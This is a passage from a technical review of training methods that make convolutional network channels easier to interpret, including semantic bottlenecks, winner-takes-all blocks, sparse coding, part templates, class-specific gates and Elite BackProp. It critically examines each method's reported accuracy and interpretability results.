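| Late | 1×50 | 40 | 77.5% | 23 | 77.2% |
| Late | 2×10 | 19 | 75.4% | 17 | 77.4% |
| Late | 2×50 | 31 | 75.6% | 23 | 78.0% |

Losch and colleagues conclude that about 20 channels are enough to retain full performance from stage 4 onwards. This somewhat overstates their results, since most of the networks with about 20 active channels lost around two points, and one lost more than five. Still, MS-OCRNet loses only 2.1 points when it passes information at stage 4 through 11 channels that are either on or off, instead of 1,024 channels with exact values.

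The USB does worse than the SSB early in the network and better late. At stage 3 of PSPNet, the best USB reaches 73.3% and the SSB 76.4%. After the pyramid module, the best USB reaches 77.5% and the SSB 74.7%. The late result fits the idea that named concepts restrict the network more than competition does, but some of the gap may come from chance differences in training. After the pyramid module, a 2×50 USB scored 1.9 points lower than a 1×50 USB, even though it can represent anything the 1×50 USB can.

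Adding groups helps because it multiplies the possible combinations. One group of 50 channels provides 50 codes for a location, while three groups of ten provide 1,000 with fewer channels. In a series of experiments that used less compute, in which the unmodified PSPNet scored 76.2%, adding groups helped most at stage 3, where accuracy rose from 61.8% with a single group of 50 to 68.7% with three groups of 20. At stage 4 and after the pyramid module, accuracy approached the baseline with about 50 channels in total, and adding more improved it little.

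However, using several groups partly brings back the problem the USB was meant to remove. With four groups, four channels are active at every location, and what the location represents may depend on all four. Only a USB with a single group has exactly one active channel per location.

### Higher scores after stage 3

USBs align best with the 19 Cityscapes classes. For these classes, Losch and colleagues report that AUiC rose from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 at stage 4, and from 0.1 to 0.6 at the late locations. The "up to six-fold" improvement in their abstract fits the late locations but not stage 4, where the figures in the text imply an almost twelve-fold increase. Both factors overstate how much clearer the channels became, because AUiC is biased towards narrow layers.

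For each location, Losch and colleagues chose the USB with the best balance between accuracy and AUiC. At stage 4 this was the one with a single group of 50, so the score of nearly 0.6 belongs to that USB and not to the more accurate stage 4 USBs in the table above. Its segmentation mIoU was 72.4% in PSPNet and 75.9% in MS-OCRNet, 5.2 and 3.7 points below the original networks. The SSBs at stage 4 lowered mIoU by only 0.2 and 1.8 points, but they aligned less well with the Cityscapes classes.

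At stage 3, the SSBs improved AUiC but the USBs did not. Losch and colleagues suggest that a network may need distributed representations that early. A simpler reading is that stage 3 does contain features that match concepts, since the SSB found some, but that the segmentation task does not reward the USB for isolating them. Competition makes channels exclusive, but whether an exclusive channel also matches a concept depends on what the later layers use it for.

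The stage 3 result also confirms that the stability score S is a poor measure of meaning. The USBs were almost as stable at stage 3 as at stage 4, but only the stage 4 channels matched concepts better than the original channels did.

### Parts of the answer or the answer itself

A more serious drawback of alignment with the Cityscapes classes is that these classes are the network's output. A channel that is active on cars at stage 4 may only show that the network has already recognised a car, not which wheels, windows or outlines led it to do so.

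The activation maps support this concern. After stage 5 of MS-OCRNet, Losch and colleagues show one USB channel active on roads, another on buildings, and three more on pedestrians, riders, and bicycles or motorcycles respectively. The maps are clean, and each channel marks the same thing in every picture shown, but the Cityscapes labels already separate pedestrians from riders. The maps after stage 4 show much the same categories with rougher edges. The SSB after stage 5, by contrast, separates car wheels from bicycle wheels and legs from torsos.

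This is expected given the training. A USB has few codes for each location, and it is trained only to help pick one of 19 classes. Identifying the class takes at most 4.2 bits, which fits into the 5.6 bits of a single group of 50 channels. Using codes for wheels and windows would help only if the later layers could recognise a car from them better than the USB can directly.

Losch and colleagues left whole objects such as "car" out of the SSB to avoid moving the task to an earlier layer, but the USB scores best with a layer where this seems to have happened. The difference matters for diagnosing errors. When PSPNet mistook construction beacons for people, the SSB's "skin" channel suggested that colour was the cause. A USB channel for people would probably have been active on the beacons too, repeating the error without showing its cause.

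The USB reads the frozen stage 4 features through a single 1x1 convolution, so those features must already separate the classes quite well, several layers before the output. Losch and colleagues see this as a clue that each stage of a segmentation network brings the features closer to the final labels. The USB can also help to locate an error. If it already marks the beacons as people, the error did not start in the later layers. One could measure how much of the task is complete at the USB by assigning each channel to its most frequent class and scoring the result without the later layers, but Losch and colleagues did not report such a test.

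### Winner-takes-all blocks

The USB places competition in one narrow layer, but channels can also compete in many layers of a network of normal width. *DISCOVER* (Panousis and Chatzis, 2023) divides the units of a layer into small blocks and lets only one unit per block be active. With blocks of eight, an eighth of the units are active for any input.

A winner-takes-all block applies softmax to its activations to get each unit's chance of winning, then draws a winner at random using those probabilities. In a block with activations of 3, 1, 0.5 and −1, the first unit wins 81% of the time. When it wins, it passes on its activation of 3, and the other three pass on zero. The USB's winner would pass on only a 1, so the exact values in a winner-takes-all block can carry more unnamed information. The block still draws winners at random after training, so the same picture can activate different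 units on different runs, which makes a particular decision harder to explain.

The training loss contains a term that pushes the units in each block towards equal chances of being active, whereas the entropy penalty in the USB favours certainty. The random draw still allows only one active unit per block, whatever the chances are.

The table shows the accuracy of three networks with different block sizes. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, trained here to recognise scenes. DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between the patches. Both classify objects in ImageNet.

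| Network | No competition | Blocks of 2 | Larger blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 52.3% | 53.9% | 51.0% (4), 49.5% (8) |
| DeiT-Tiny | 72.2% | 72.5% | 71.7% (8), 71.1% (16), 70.5% (24) |
| DeiT-Small | 77.0% | 77.3% | 77.0% (12), 76.7% (16) |

Blocks of two cause no loss in performance, and the transformers lose little even with much larger blocks. The convolutional network loses more, dropping 2.8 points with blocks of eight, compared with 0.5 for DeiT-Tiny.

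Panousis and Chatzis labelled units with a version of CLIP-Dissect to test whether competition made them easier to name. Averaged over four sets of pictures, the method gave exactly the right class name to 78.0% of output units in the ordinary DeiT-Tiny, 78.1% with blocks of eight and 78.3% with blocks of 16. The ten-point gain that they call "staggering", on one of the four sets, is between an ordinary ResNet-50 and a competitive transformer. On the same pictures, the ordinary DeiT-Tiny scored 53.0% and the version with blocks of eight 53.1%. In hidden layers, the generated labels were slightly closer in meaning to class names with competition than without.

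The gain in sparsity is larger, though not quite as large as it looks. In the last block of DeiT-Tiny, which has 768 units, one picture activated 757 units without competition and 48 with blocks of 16. The count of 757 includes every unit with a nonzero value, and transformers usually use an activation function that outputs small negative numbers instead of zero. Several of the "active" units in the example have a value of −0.17, which is about the function's minimum. The units' labels are also not always sensible. For the same picture, the strongest label in the version with blocks of eight was "white fur under tail" and the second strongest was "a cucumber plant".

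Later work has varied both the number of winners and the units that compete. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) lets a fixed number *k* of units win and uses separate learned weights to choose them, so a unit's activation doesn't also have to determine whether it stays active. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) makes whole groups of neurons compete, using only extra terms in the loss. The groups specialised in different kinds of data without reducing accuracy, but the experiments were small and divided only a few layers into groups. A specialised group also gives coarser information than a readable channel, since it can show which part of the network handles a picture while its individual channels remain unclear.

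### Lateral inhibition

In the nervous system, an active cell can suppress its neighbours, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024), in *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, built a softer form of competition on this idea. Their network, ExplaiNet, multiplies each activation by one plus its softmax share:

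z(k) = a(k) · (1 + p(k))

The layer in effect adds each original activation to its SoLU output, so nothing drops to zero and the layer is not sparse. Activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3 become 1.43, 1.08 and 0.36, with the strongest growing most. With activations of 5, 1 and 0, the strongest nearly doubles to 9.88, while the second rises only to 1.02. The channels compete mainly during training. Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras prove that the strongest channel at a location receives larger weight updates than the others.

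ExplaiNet ranks the channels at each location by strength and records the order of the top few, because every channel remains active and a person can't read the layer by looking for the winner. A program designed to find recurring patterns in DNA then sorts these rankings into at most 96 types, called motifs. A simple statistical model, separate from the network, predicts the network's answer from the motifs, and each motif from those in the level below.

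The added layer slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A ResNet improved from 91.6% to 91.9%, and two DenseNets improved from 93.4% to 93.8% and from 94.4% to 94.6%. These gains may not all come from competition, because Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras also changed the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. They did not test larger images or tasks with many classes.

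The explanations are harder to judge. The table shows how often the model based on motifs gave the same answer as a network trained on handwritten digits.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network | 9.8% | 9.9% | 17.3% | 17.9% | 53.0% | 80.9% | 98.2% | 99.6% |

With ten digits, agreement at the first two levels is no better than guessing. Part of the reason may be that the model records only which motifs occur in a picture, not where. Most digits contain similar short strokes, so it is hard to identify a digit from a list of strokes without their positions. The last two levels predict the answer almost perfectly, but like the USB's class channels, motifs that close to the output may mostly repeat the answer. An explanation would have to trace them back to earlier levels, which works better at some levels than others. The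 model predicted motifs correctly from the level below in 98.7% of cases at level 6 but only 69.3% at level 8.

Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras did not compare channels or motifs with named concepts. A motif is a ranking of several channels, so even a clear motif would not make any single channel readable.

*ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026) applies inhibition across space instead of across channels. It borrows a rule from the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The layer averages the eight neighbours of each location in its input. A unit that is off switches on if this average is near 5/8, and a unit that is on stays on if the average is near 3/8, with smooth transitions in between. The rule is fixed, so training can only adapt the rest of the network to it.

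On small images, the activation maps became smoother and kept the shape of the object through the layers. The networks also handled noisy images better but were somewhat less accurate on clean ones. Smooth maps don't show that the channels have separate meanings, though. In most of the convolutional layers, the rule uses an average over all channels, so it cannot favor one channel over another. Two channels could follow the outline of the same digit and both still have smooth maps.

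### Sparse coding

Softmax makes channels compete whether or not they respond to the same thing. Sparse coding makes them compete only to the extent that they overlap. It keeps a dictionary of small patterns and describes an image as a sum of a few of them. A convolutional sparse coding layer has one channel per pattern, and its output is the solution z of

minimise λ · Σ|z| + ½ · ‖x − A(z)‖²

Here x is the layer's input, and A(z) is the input rebuilt by placing each channel's pattern wherever that channel is active. The first term penalises activity, the second penalises errors in the rebuilt input, and λ sets the balance between them.

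Suppose the input at one location is (1, 0), and the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). An ordinary convolution with these patterns as filters gives 1 and 0.8, so both channels respond strongly even though the first pattern alone matches the input. With λ = 0.1, sparse coding gives 0.9 and 0. The first pattern already accounts for nearly all of the input, so activating the second would increase the sparsity penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

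*The Interpretable Dictionary in Sparse Coding* (Kim, Onweller and colleagues, 2020) solved this problem with explicit inhibition between channels. Each channel charges up according to how well its pattern matches the input, and each active channel inhibits the others by its activation times the similarity of the two patterns. In the example, the second channel starts with a match of 0.8. The first inhibits it by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which leaves 0.08. This is below the threshold of 0.1, so the second channel stays off.

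One experiment compared sparse coding, using 128 patterns trained on 1,000 line graphs and bar charts, with a convolutional autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. For one patch of a chart, 5 of the 128 sparse coding channels were active, compared with all 128 in the autoencoder. Across all the charts, about 4% of the sparse coding channels' values in an image were active. The autoencoder had one filter that looked like a red diagonal line and another like a blue one, but their activation maps were almost identical, and both responded to any area with fine detail. The corresponding sparse coding channels were active only near matching lines.

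This shows that a filter's appearance can be a poor guide to its activations in an ordinary network and a better one under sparse coding. But the evidence is also limited because Kim and colleagues picked the examples by eye, and because charts consist of a few simple shapes, which suit a small dictionary. The network only rebuilt its input, so the experiment can't show how sparse coding affects accuracy on other tasks.

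In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) replaced the first convolutional layer of a ResNet with a sparse coding layer and trained the network as usual. Solving the layer's minimisation problem exactly for every image would be slow, so they ran only two steps of an algorithm that approaches the solution. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) points out that each step of such an algorithm has the form of a network layer, so ordinary training can adjust the dictionary through these steps.

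| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 77.8% | 69.0% |
| With sparse coding | 95.2% | 78.3% | 69.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 95.6% | 78.4% | 72.8% |
| With sparse coding | 95.6% | 78.5% | 72.7% |

Accuracy is about the same in every pair. Replacing all the convolutional layers of the ResNet-18 instead of just the first gave 69.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The main drawback is the extra computation. On ImageNet, the ResNet-18 with one sparse coding layer trained on 1,800 images per second instead of 2,100 and needed about 50% more memory. An earlier sparse coding network trained on only 51 images per second.

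The sparse coding layer also made the network more resistant to noise. On CIFAR-10 images with added Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy from 44.4% to 50.6%, and to 64.9% when Dai and colleagues increased λ to suit the amount of noise. A higher λ makes the layer discard more of what the dictionary can't describe with a few patterns, which includes most random noise.

Dai and colleagues also claim better interpretability, but they call their evidence preliminary. The claim is plausible for the first layer, whose patterns are small patches of colour that a person can look at directly. In a deeper layer, each pattern combines channels from the previous layer. Sparse coding guarantees that few of these combinations are active at once, but a person can interpret them only if they can also interpret the channels being combined.

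## Training filters to respond to one part or one class

A semantic bottleneck makes a layer easier to inspect partly by leaving fewer channels. Designers can also keep the layer at full width and add a term to the training loss that discourages each channel from responding in several places or to several classes. Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2018), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each channel of a late layer to represent one part of one kind of object, such as the head of a cat. They trained with labels for whole images, not parts, so they had to define a "part" in the loss by the shape of the activation map alone.

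### A template for each position

The method assumes that each picture shows a single object and that a channel's part occurs on it only once. A good activation map then has one compact patch of high values. On a map with n rows and n columns, the centre of that patch can be at any of n² positions, and each position has a template, which is a grid of the values that the map should ideally follow:

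t(i, j) = τ · max(1 − β · d/n, −1)

Here d is the number of steps along rows and columns from (i, j) to the centre. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4 and τ to 0.5/n². Another template, which represents pictures without the part, is −τ everywhere.

Suppose a channel has a 5 by 5 activation map for a photograph of a cat, with a strong patch on the head and a weaker one on a leg. The highest activation is 5, in row 2 and column 2, so the template centred there applies. Each cell below shows the activation times the template's value, leaving out the common factor τ.

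| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 × −0.6 | 1 × 0.2 | 0 × −0.6 | 0 × −1 | 0 × −1 |
| 2 | 1 × 0.2 | 5 × 1 | 2 × 0.2 | 0 × −0.6 | 0 × −1 |
| 3 | 0 × −0.6 | 1 × 0.2 | 0 × −0.6 | 0 × −1 | 0 × −1 |
| 4 | 0 × −1 | 0 × −0.6 | 0 × −1 | 3 × −1 | 0 × −1 |
| 5 | 0 × −1 | 0 × −1 | 0 × −1 | 1 × −1 | 0 × −1 |

The network uses the template as a mask by carrying out these multiplications and replacing negative products with zero. The peak on the head keeps its value of 5, its four neighbours shrink to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the response to the leg becomes zero. The next layer receives only the masked map.

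The mask stays in the network after training. The network then has no label showing whether the picture contains the part, so it always uses the template for the peak's position and never the one for a missing part. If a channel for cat heads responds at all to a picture without a cat, the mask still lets one patch of that response through.

### Why the loss favours one place and one category

The sum of the products in the table measures how well the map fits the template. It is 5 + 1 − 4 = 2, and it would be 6 without the response to the leg. The fit is −6.8 for the template with its centre on the leg and −14 for the template that stands for a missing part. Zhang and colleagues turn the fit, with τ included, into a probability:

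p(x | T) = exp(Σ x · t) / Z(T)

Here x is the activation map, T is a template, and Z(T) adds up the same exponential over all of the channel's maps in the training set. The loss for one channel is

Loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x | T) · log( p(x | T) / p(x) )

where the first sum runs over the templates and the second over the maps. This is the negative of the mutual information between maps and templates. Minimising it makes each map as informative as possible about which template it belongs to.

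Zhang and colleagues show that the loss equals a constant plus two kinds of uncertainty. The first is about whether the picture belongs to the channel's category, and it is low if the channel responds strongly to that category and hardly at all to others. The second is about where the part is. Its entropy is close to zero when the map has a single sharp patch, and 0.69 when the map has two equally good patches, because both positions are then equally likely.

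During training, the method simplifies the calculation by using one template per picture. It assigns each channel to the category whose pictures activate it most. If a picture belongs to that category, the method uses the template at the peak; otherwise, it uses the template for a missing part. If the map fits that template better than the others, training raises the activations where the template is positive and lowers them where it is negative. In the example, the response to the cat's head would grow and the response to its leg would shrink. If the channel is assigned to cats and the picture shows a dog, all the channel's activations shrink.

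An ordinary wheel channel would peak at both visible wheels of a car, and this loss would suppress one of those peaks. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they expect shapes that repeat across an object to be textures rather than parts. They suggest that the left and right eyes could have separate channels, since their surroundings differ.

### Part interpretability and location instability

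Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet and three versions of VGG. In each network they converted the last convolutional layer and added another converted layer above it. They left out residual networks, in which skip connections mix the patterns of different filters in one map. The pictures came from three collections with annotated animal parts: Pascal VOC Part (six kinds of animal), a set of 30 kinds of animal from the ILSVRC 2013 detection challenge, and the CUB birds. Most of the networks only had to tell pictures of one kind of animal from other pictures.

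The first measure, part interpretability, starts like Network Dissection, with the top 0.5% of each channel's activations. A channel matches a part in a picture if the IoU of the activated region and the part exceeds 0.2. For each part, Zhang and colleagues compute the share of pictures containing it in which the channel matches it. The channel's score is its highest share for any part. A channel that matches the head in 60 of 100 pictures with heads and the torso in 30 of 100 pictures with torsos scores 0.60. The layer's score is the average over its channels.

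The second measure, location instability, uses only the position of the peak. In each picture, the distance from the peak to a landmark, such as the centre of the head, is divided by the picture's diagonal. The score is the standard deviation of this distance across pictures, averaged over landmarks and channels, so lower is better. If the distances in three pictures are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11, the standard deviation is 0.008. If the channel responds to the head in two pictures and the tail in the third, the distances might be 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

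The table shows both scores on Pascal VOC Part for networks that recognise a single kind of animal.

| Network | Part interpretability, ordinary | Part interpretability, with templates | Location instability, ordinary | Location instability, with templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 0.141 | 0.088 |
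| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 0.139 | 0.089 |

On average, both measures improved for every network, and results for location instability were similar on the other two collections. Part interpretability fell in only one case, the VGG-S for sheep, from 0.287 to 0.251.

However, part interpretability rewards compact responses, which the mask produces by construction. Zhang and colleagues computed the score after applying the mask, which leaves one compact patch, whereas the ordinary networks had no mask to remove stray responses. The parts were also large because Zhang and colleagues merged smaller ones, for instance a bird's beak and eyes into its head, and its wings and neck into its torso. A compact patch somewhere on the animal has a fair chance of overlapping with one of four or five parts that large. The score also uses only pictures of the channel's own category, so responses to anything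 else do not lower it.

Location instability avoids some of these problems. It doesn't depend on the size of the patch, and a channel can score well for detecting a part without a name, such as half of a head. It fails for animals like snakes, whose parts move relative to each other, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Scores may also depend too much on position. They cropped the pictures to the animal, so a channel that always peaks in the middle could have a fairly stable distance to the head. A baseline with fixed peaks would show how much this contributes, but they did not report one.

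Neither measure penalises duplicates. When Zhang and colleagues named the channels of a network for horses by hand, 75% of them represented the torso.

### The mask does most of the work

*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the longer account of the method, includes two comparisons that the original lacked. The first uses an ordinary network with one more ordinary layer, because the converted networks also had an extra layer. The second uses a network with the mask but without the loss. The table gives location instability on Pascal VOC Part.

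| Network | Ordinary | Ordinary with extra layer | Mask without loss | Mask and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

Nearly all the improvement here comes from the mask. The loss makes almost no difference, and VGG-16 scores slightly better without it.

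This is surprising because a mask can't move a channel's own peak, where the template has its highest value. The likely explanation is that these scores describe the top layer, whose inputs are masked maps from the converted layer below. Those maps already contain only small isolated patches, so the top layer's peaks can't be far from them.

In the lower converted layer, which has ordinary inputs, the loss has a clearer effect. In VGG-16, the mask reduced location instability from 0.139 to 0.134, and adding the loss reduced it to 0.126. On the 30 animals, the mask reduced it from 0.142 to 0.136, and adding the loss reduced it to 0.118. These gains are much smaller than the headline improvement.

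Zhang and colleagues also measure semantic purity, the share of a channel's total activation that lies where the mask is positive. In the example with the cat, that is 10 out of 14, or 0.71. The loss raised average purity on Pascal VOC Part from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16 and from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M. Even with the loss, over 40% of the activation in VGG-16 lay outside the mask. The loss also trains each map to fit the same templates that define purity, so the increase only confirms that training reduced the loss. A channel with high purity could still respond to a head in one picture and a tail in the next.

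The loss also makes channels more selective for one category, another property it optimises directly. In a VGG-16 trained on six animals with softmax classification, a channel's average peak was 21 times as high on its own category as on the others with the loss, and 11 times as high without it. In VGG-M, the ratio was 5.6 with the loss and 4.3 without it.

A more independent test used one channel at a time to tell birds from random pictures, by checking whether the channel's peak activation exceeded a threshold. In VGG-16, average accuracy rose from 72.1% for ordinary channels to 82.4% for converted ones. The converted channels are more useful individually, but the test doesn't show that a person could say what each one detects.

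### What happened to accuracy

Networks that recognised a single kind of animal became less accurate in all comparisons. On Pascal VOC Part, AlexNet fell from 95.4% to 93.9%, and VGG-16 fell from 98.7% to 95.4%, more than tripling its error rate. With the mask alone, VGG-16 reached 97.0%, so the mask and the loss each seem to lower its accuracy by about 1.6 points. In VGG-S, however, adding the loss to the mask raised accuracy from 93.8% to 95.5%.

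Networks that had to distinguish several animals became more accurate. With a softmax over the six animals, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M, from 78.2% to 86.1% for VGG-S and from 89.7% to 91.6% for VGG-16. The ordinary networks in this comparison did not have the extra layer, which may explain some of the gain.

The results for the 30 animal categories look better than they are because Zhang and colleagues treated each category as a separate yes-or-no question and averaged the accuracies. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73% and the converted one 97.99%, but a network that always output "no" would score 96.67%, since it would be right on 29 of the 30 questions for every picture.

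They expect accuracy to suffer when there are many categories, because each category would get only a few channels. The method also made networks slightly easier to fool with adversarial changes to a picture, although the difference was small compared with the variation between pictures.

### Gates for each class

In *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) kept the idea of one class per channel but dropped the restriction to one place. Their network has a table of gates, with a row for each class and a column for each channel of the last convolutional layer. Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, and every channel has a gate of 1 for at least one class. During some training epochs, the network multiplies the channels by the row for the picture's true class and must classify the picture from what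 remains.

Suppose three channels have activations of 3, 2 and 1 for a picture of a car, and the gates for "car" are 1, 0 and 0.4. The gated activations are 3, 0 and 0.4. The network then has to recognise the car almost entirely from the first channel. The full loss is

Loss = CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁ · CE(y, ŷ_gated) + λ₂ · max(0, Σ G − g)

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, y is the true class, ŷ and ŷ_gated are the predictions without and with the gates, and ΣG is the sum of all gates. The last term, given here in its simplest form, applies only when the gates add up to more than a chosen limit g. Training learns the gates along with the weights, so it can give one class more channels than another or let similar classes share some. In most experiments, one epoch in three used the gates. After training, the network runs without them.

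The true label selects the row of gates, so the pattern of blocked channels reveals the label to later layers. Those layers could use the pattern to predict the class without any channel becoming specific to a class. If anything prevents this, it is that the same weights must also work in the epochs without gates.

Liang and colleagues tested whether the channels specialised by measuring the mutual information between each channel's average activation and each class. They took the highest value for each channel and averaged these values over the channels. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, this score rose from 0.112 to 0.160. The maximum with ten equally common classes is about 0.325, so the average channel went from about a third of the possible information about its best class to about half. Removing the channels with a high gate for "plane" left the network unable to recognise planes.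 An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its channels that planes activated most.

The score measures almost exactly what the gates encourage, and it doesn't measure readability below the level of a class. A channel that responds to wings, blue sky and runways would have high mutual information with "plane" despite having three meanings. A localisation test gives some evidence that the channels respond to the object itself. For cats in Pascal VOC, the average IoU between a single channel's activation map and the object rose from 0.38 to 0.47.

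Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 91.7% to 91.9%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.8%, although Liang and colleagues say their method does not reduce accuracy.

### A few elite channels per class

*Elite BackProp* limits the number of channels that respond to a class instead of the number of classes that a channel responds to. Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, keep a running total of how strongly each channel responds to each class. The K channels with the highest totals for a class are its elite, and the loss penalises all other channels for responding to that class. The penalty for a channel outside the elite is its average activation on the picture multiplied by

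(the channel's total for the class) / (the total of the weakest elite channel)

Suppose K = 2, and four channels have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for "street". The first two are the elite and incur no penalty. The third has a penalty weight of 60/80 = 0.75, and the fourth has 8/80 = 0.10. The penalty is heaviest for channels that narrowly miss the elite, so it opens a gap between the elite and the rest.

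A channel can belong to the elite of several classes. Kasioumis and colleagues wanted classes to share channels because forest roads, highways and streets all have trees, and one tree channel is easier to follow than three. In one of their examples, a channel responded to both traffic signs and trees before the training and only to traffic signs afterwards. Such examples don't show how common the improvement is.

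Readability was measured by how well a short set of rules could imitate the network. Each channel was marked as active or inactive, and a decision tree was trained to predict the network's answer from these marks. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if channels A and C are active and B is not, the picture shows a highway". Fidelity is the share of pictures for which the rules give the same answer as the network. The table compares an ordinary VGG-16 with three sparse versions on the six animals from Pascal VOC. K-winners-take-all keeps only the *k* strongest activations in a layer. EASR penalises channels whose average activity departs from a low target. Hoyer sparsity is higher when activity is concentrated in fewer places.

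| Training | Hoyer sparsity | Fidelity | Channels in the rules | Rules | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 57.7% | 54 | 63 | 86.5% |
| Elite BackProp | 0.86 | 72.7% | 26 | 32 | 89.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.48 | 71.2% | 48 | 53 | 91.9% |
| EASR | 0.73 | 59.3% | 42 | 41 | 87.9% |

Elite BackProp roughly halved the number of channels and rules the tree needed. Its advantage in fidelity is less clear, since k-winners-take-all came within 1.5 points. K-winners-take-all also produced a more accurate network, with hardly any extra sparsity by the Hoyer measure. On the three types of road, fidelity rose less, from 82.4% to 89.9%, but the number of channels in the rules fell further, from 44 to 12.

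These measures are less directly tied to the loss than those of Zhang or Liang and their colleagues, because nothing in the loss refers to a decision tree. They also measure readability less directly. The rules for the animals still disagree with the network on more than a quarter of the pictures, so Rudin's objection to explanations that only imitate a model applies. Even a perfectly faithful rule is only as clear as the channels it uses, and Kasioumis and colleagues did not compare the channels with annotated concepts.

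They also note a possible loophole, in which the layer after the penalised one uses larger weights to amplify weak activations, as can happen with the softmax linear units described earlier. They recommend limiting those weights, although doing so made no significant difference in their preliminary tests.

### Groups of channels that share a concept

In *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021) criticised the mask of Zhang and colleagues for discarding weak activations, which they argued can limit what the network represents. Their own method uses only penalties and leaves the network's computation unchanged. It also assigns concepts to groups of channels instead of single channels, in the hope that a group captures a concept more robustly.

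Before training, they divide the channels of each layer into groups of equal size. Three terms then shape the groups. The first makes the channels of a group active in the same places. A sigmoid function turns each activation map into values between 0 and 1, and the loss compares two such maps ψ₁ and ψ₂ using

D = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖ / (‖ψ₁‖ + ‖ψ₂‖ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖)

where ‖·‖ adds up absolute values. If the maps contain only zeros and ones, D is 1 minus their IoU. For example, with 10 and 8 active locations, of which 6 are shared, the maps differ at 6 locations and D is 12/24, or 0.5.

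The second term penalises activity far from the centre of a channel's response, so it favours one compact region, but less strictly than the templates do. The third term replaces weight decay. It adds up the overall size of the weights in each group, which favours networks that rely on a few groups, with small weights in the rest. None of the three terms uses class labels.

Varshneya and colleagues evaluated the result with the number of unique detectors, added up over the layers they measured.

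| Network | Pictures | Ordinary | Third term only | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Places365 | 130 | 173 | 185 |
| AlexNet with batch normalisation | Places365 | 148 | 157 | 166 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 136 | 137 | 141 |
| VGG-16 | Places365 | 315 | – | 332 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 259 | – | 266 |

The largest gain is for AlexNet on Places365, where replacing weight decay accounts for 43 of the 55 additional detectors. The terms that define a concept group account for the other 12. The remaining gains are between about 3% and 12%. Varshneya and colleagues downloaded the ordinary networks instead of training them, so differences in training could explain some of these smaller gains.

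This evaluation is nevertheless the most independent of the four, because the loss doesn't refer to annotated concepts and making channels overlap should, if anything, lower the number of different concepts in a layer. The largest drop in accuracy was 1.2 points, on ImageNet, and there was no drop for VGG-16 on Places365.

The benefit is clearer in an experiment with artificial pictures. Each picture contained two shapes, either squares, circles or triangles, in red, blue or green. The shapes, colours and their combinations made 15 concepts. When the network was trained only to detect whether a square was present, its second layer had detectors for 10 concepts with ordinary training and 14 with all three terms. When the labels specified every shape and colour, the network learned the concepts well either way. The additional terms therefore seem most useful when the task does little to make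 the network separate concepts.

### Features that do not fit

Each of these methods makes an assumption about what a good channel looks like, and it can only succeed with features that fit.

| Method | What training encourages | Can classes share a channel? | Suited to textures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position templates | One compact patch per picture, one category per channel | No | No |
| Class-specific gates | One or a few classes per channel | Only a few | Yes |
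| Elite BackProp | A few channels per class | Yes | Yes |
| Concept groups | Channels of a group active in the same compact region | Yes | Partly |

The templates exclude the most, because they make each channel respond to a single spot, while foliage, brick and road surfaces cover large areas. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit textures, early layers or pictures with more than one object. It would be a poor choice for the street scenes of Losch and colleagues, where the mask would keep one car and delete the others. The spatial term of Varshneya and colleagues has a milder form of the same bias, since it penalises any response that spreads across the picture.

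Tying channels to classes requires duplicate channels for parts that classes have in common. Zhang and colleagues assume that the eyes of cats and dogs look different enough in context to need separate channels. This may be reasonable for six animals, but a network for a thousand classes would need many versions of "eye", "wheel" and "leg". The ResNet-18 that Liang and colleagues trained on ImageNet has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, so with one class per channel, at least 488 classes would have none. Their gates let classes share channels but keep sharing rare, with the gates for each channel adding up to about 1.6 on average. This may partly explain why accuracy fell on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10.

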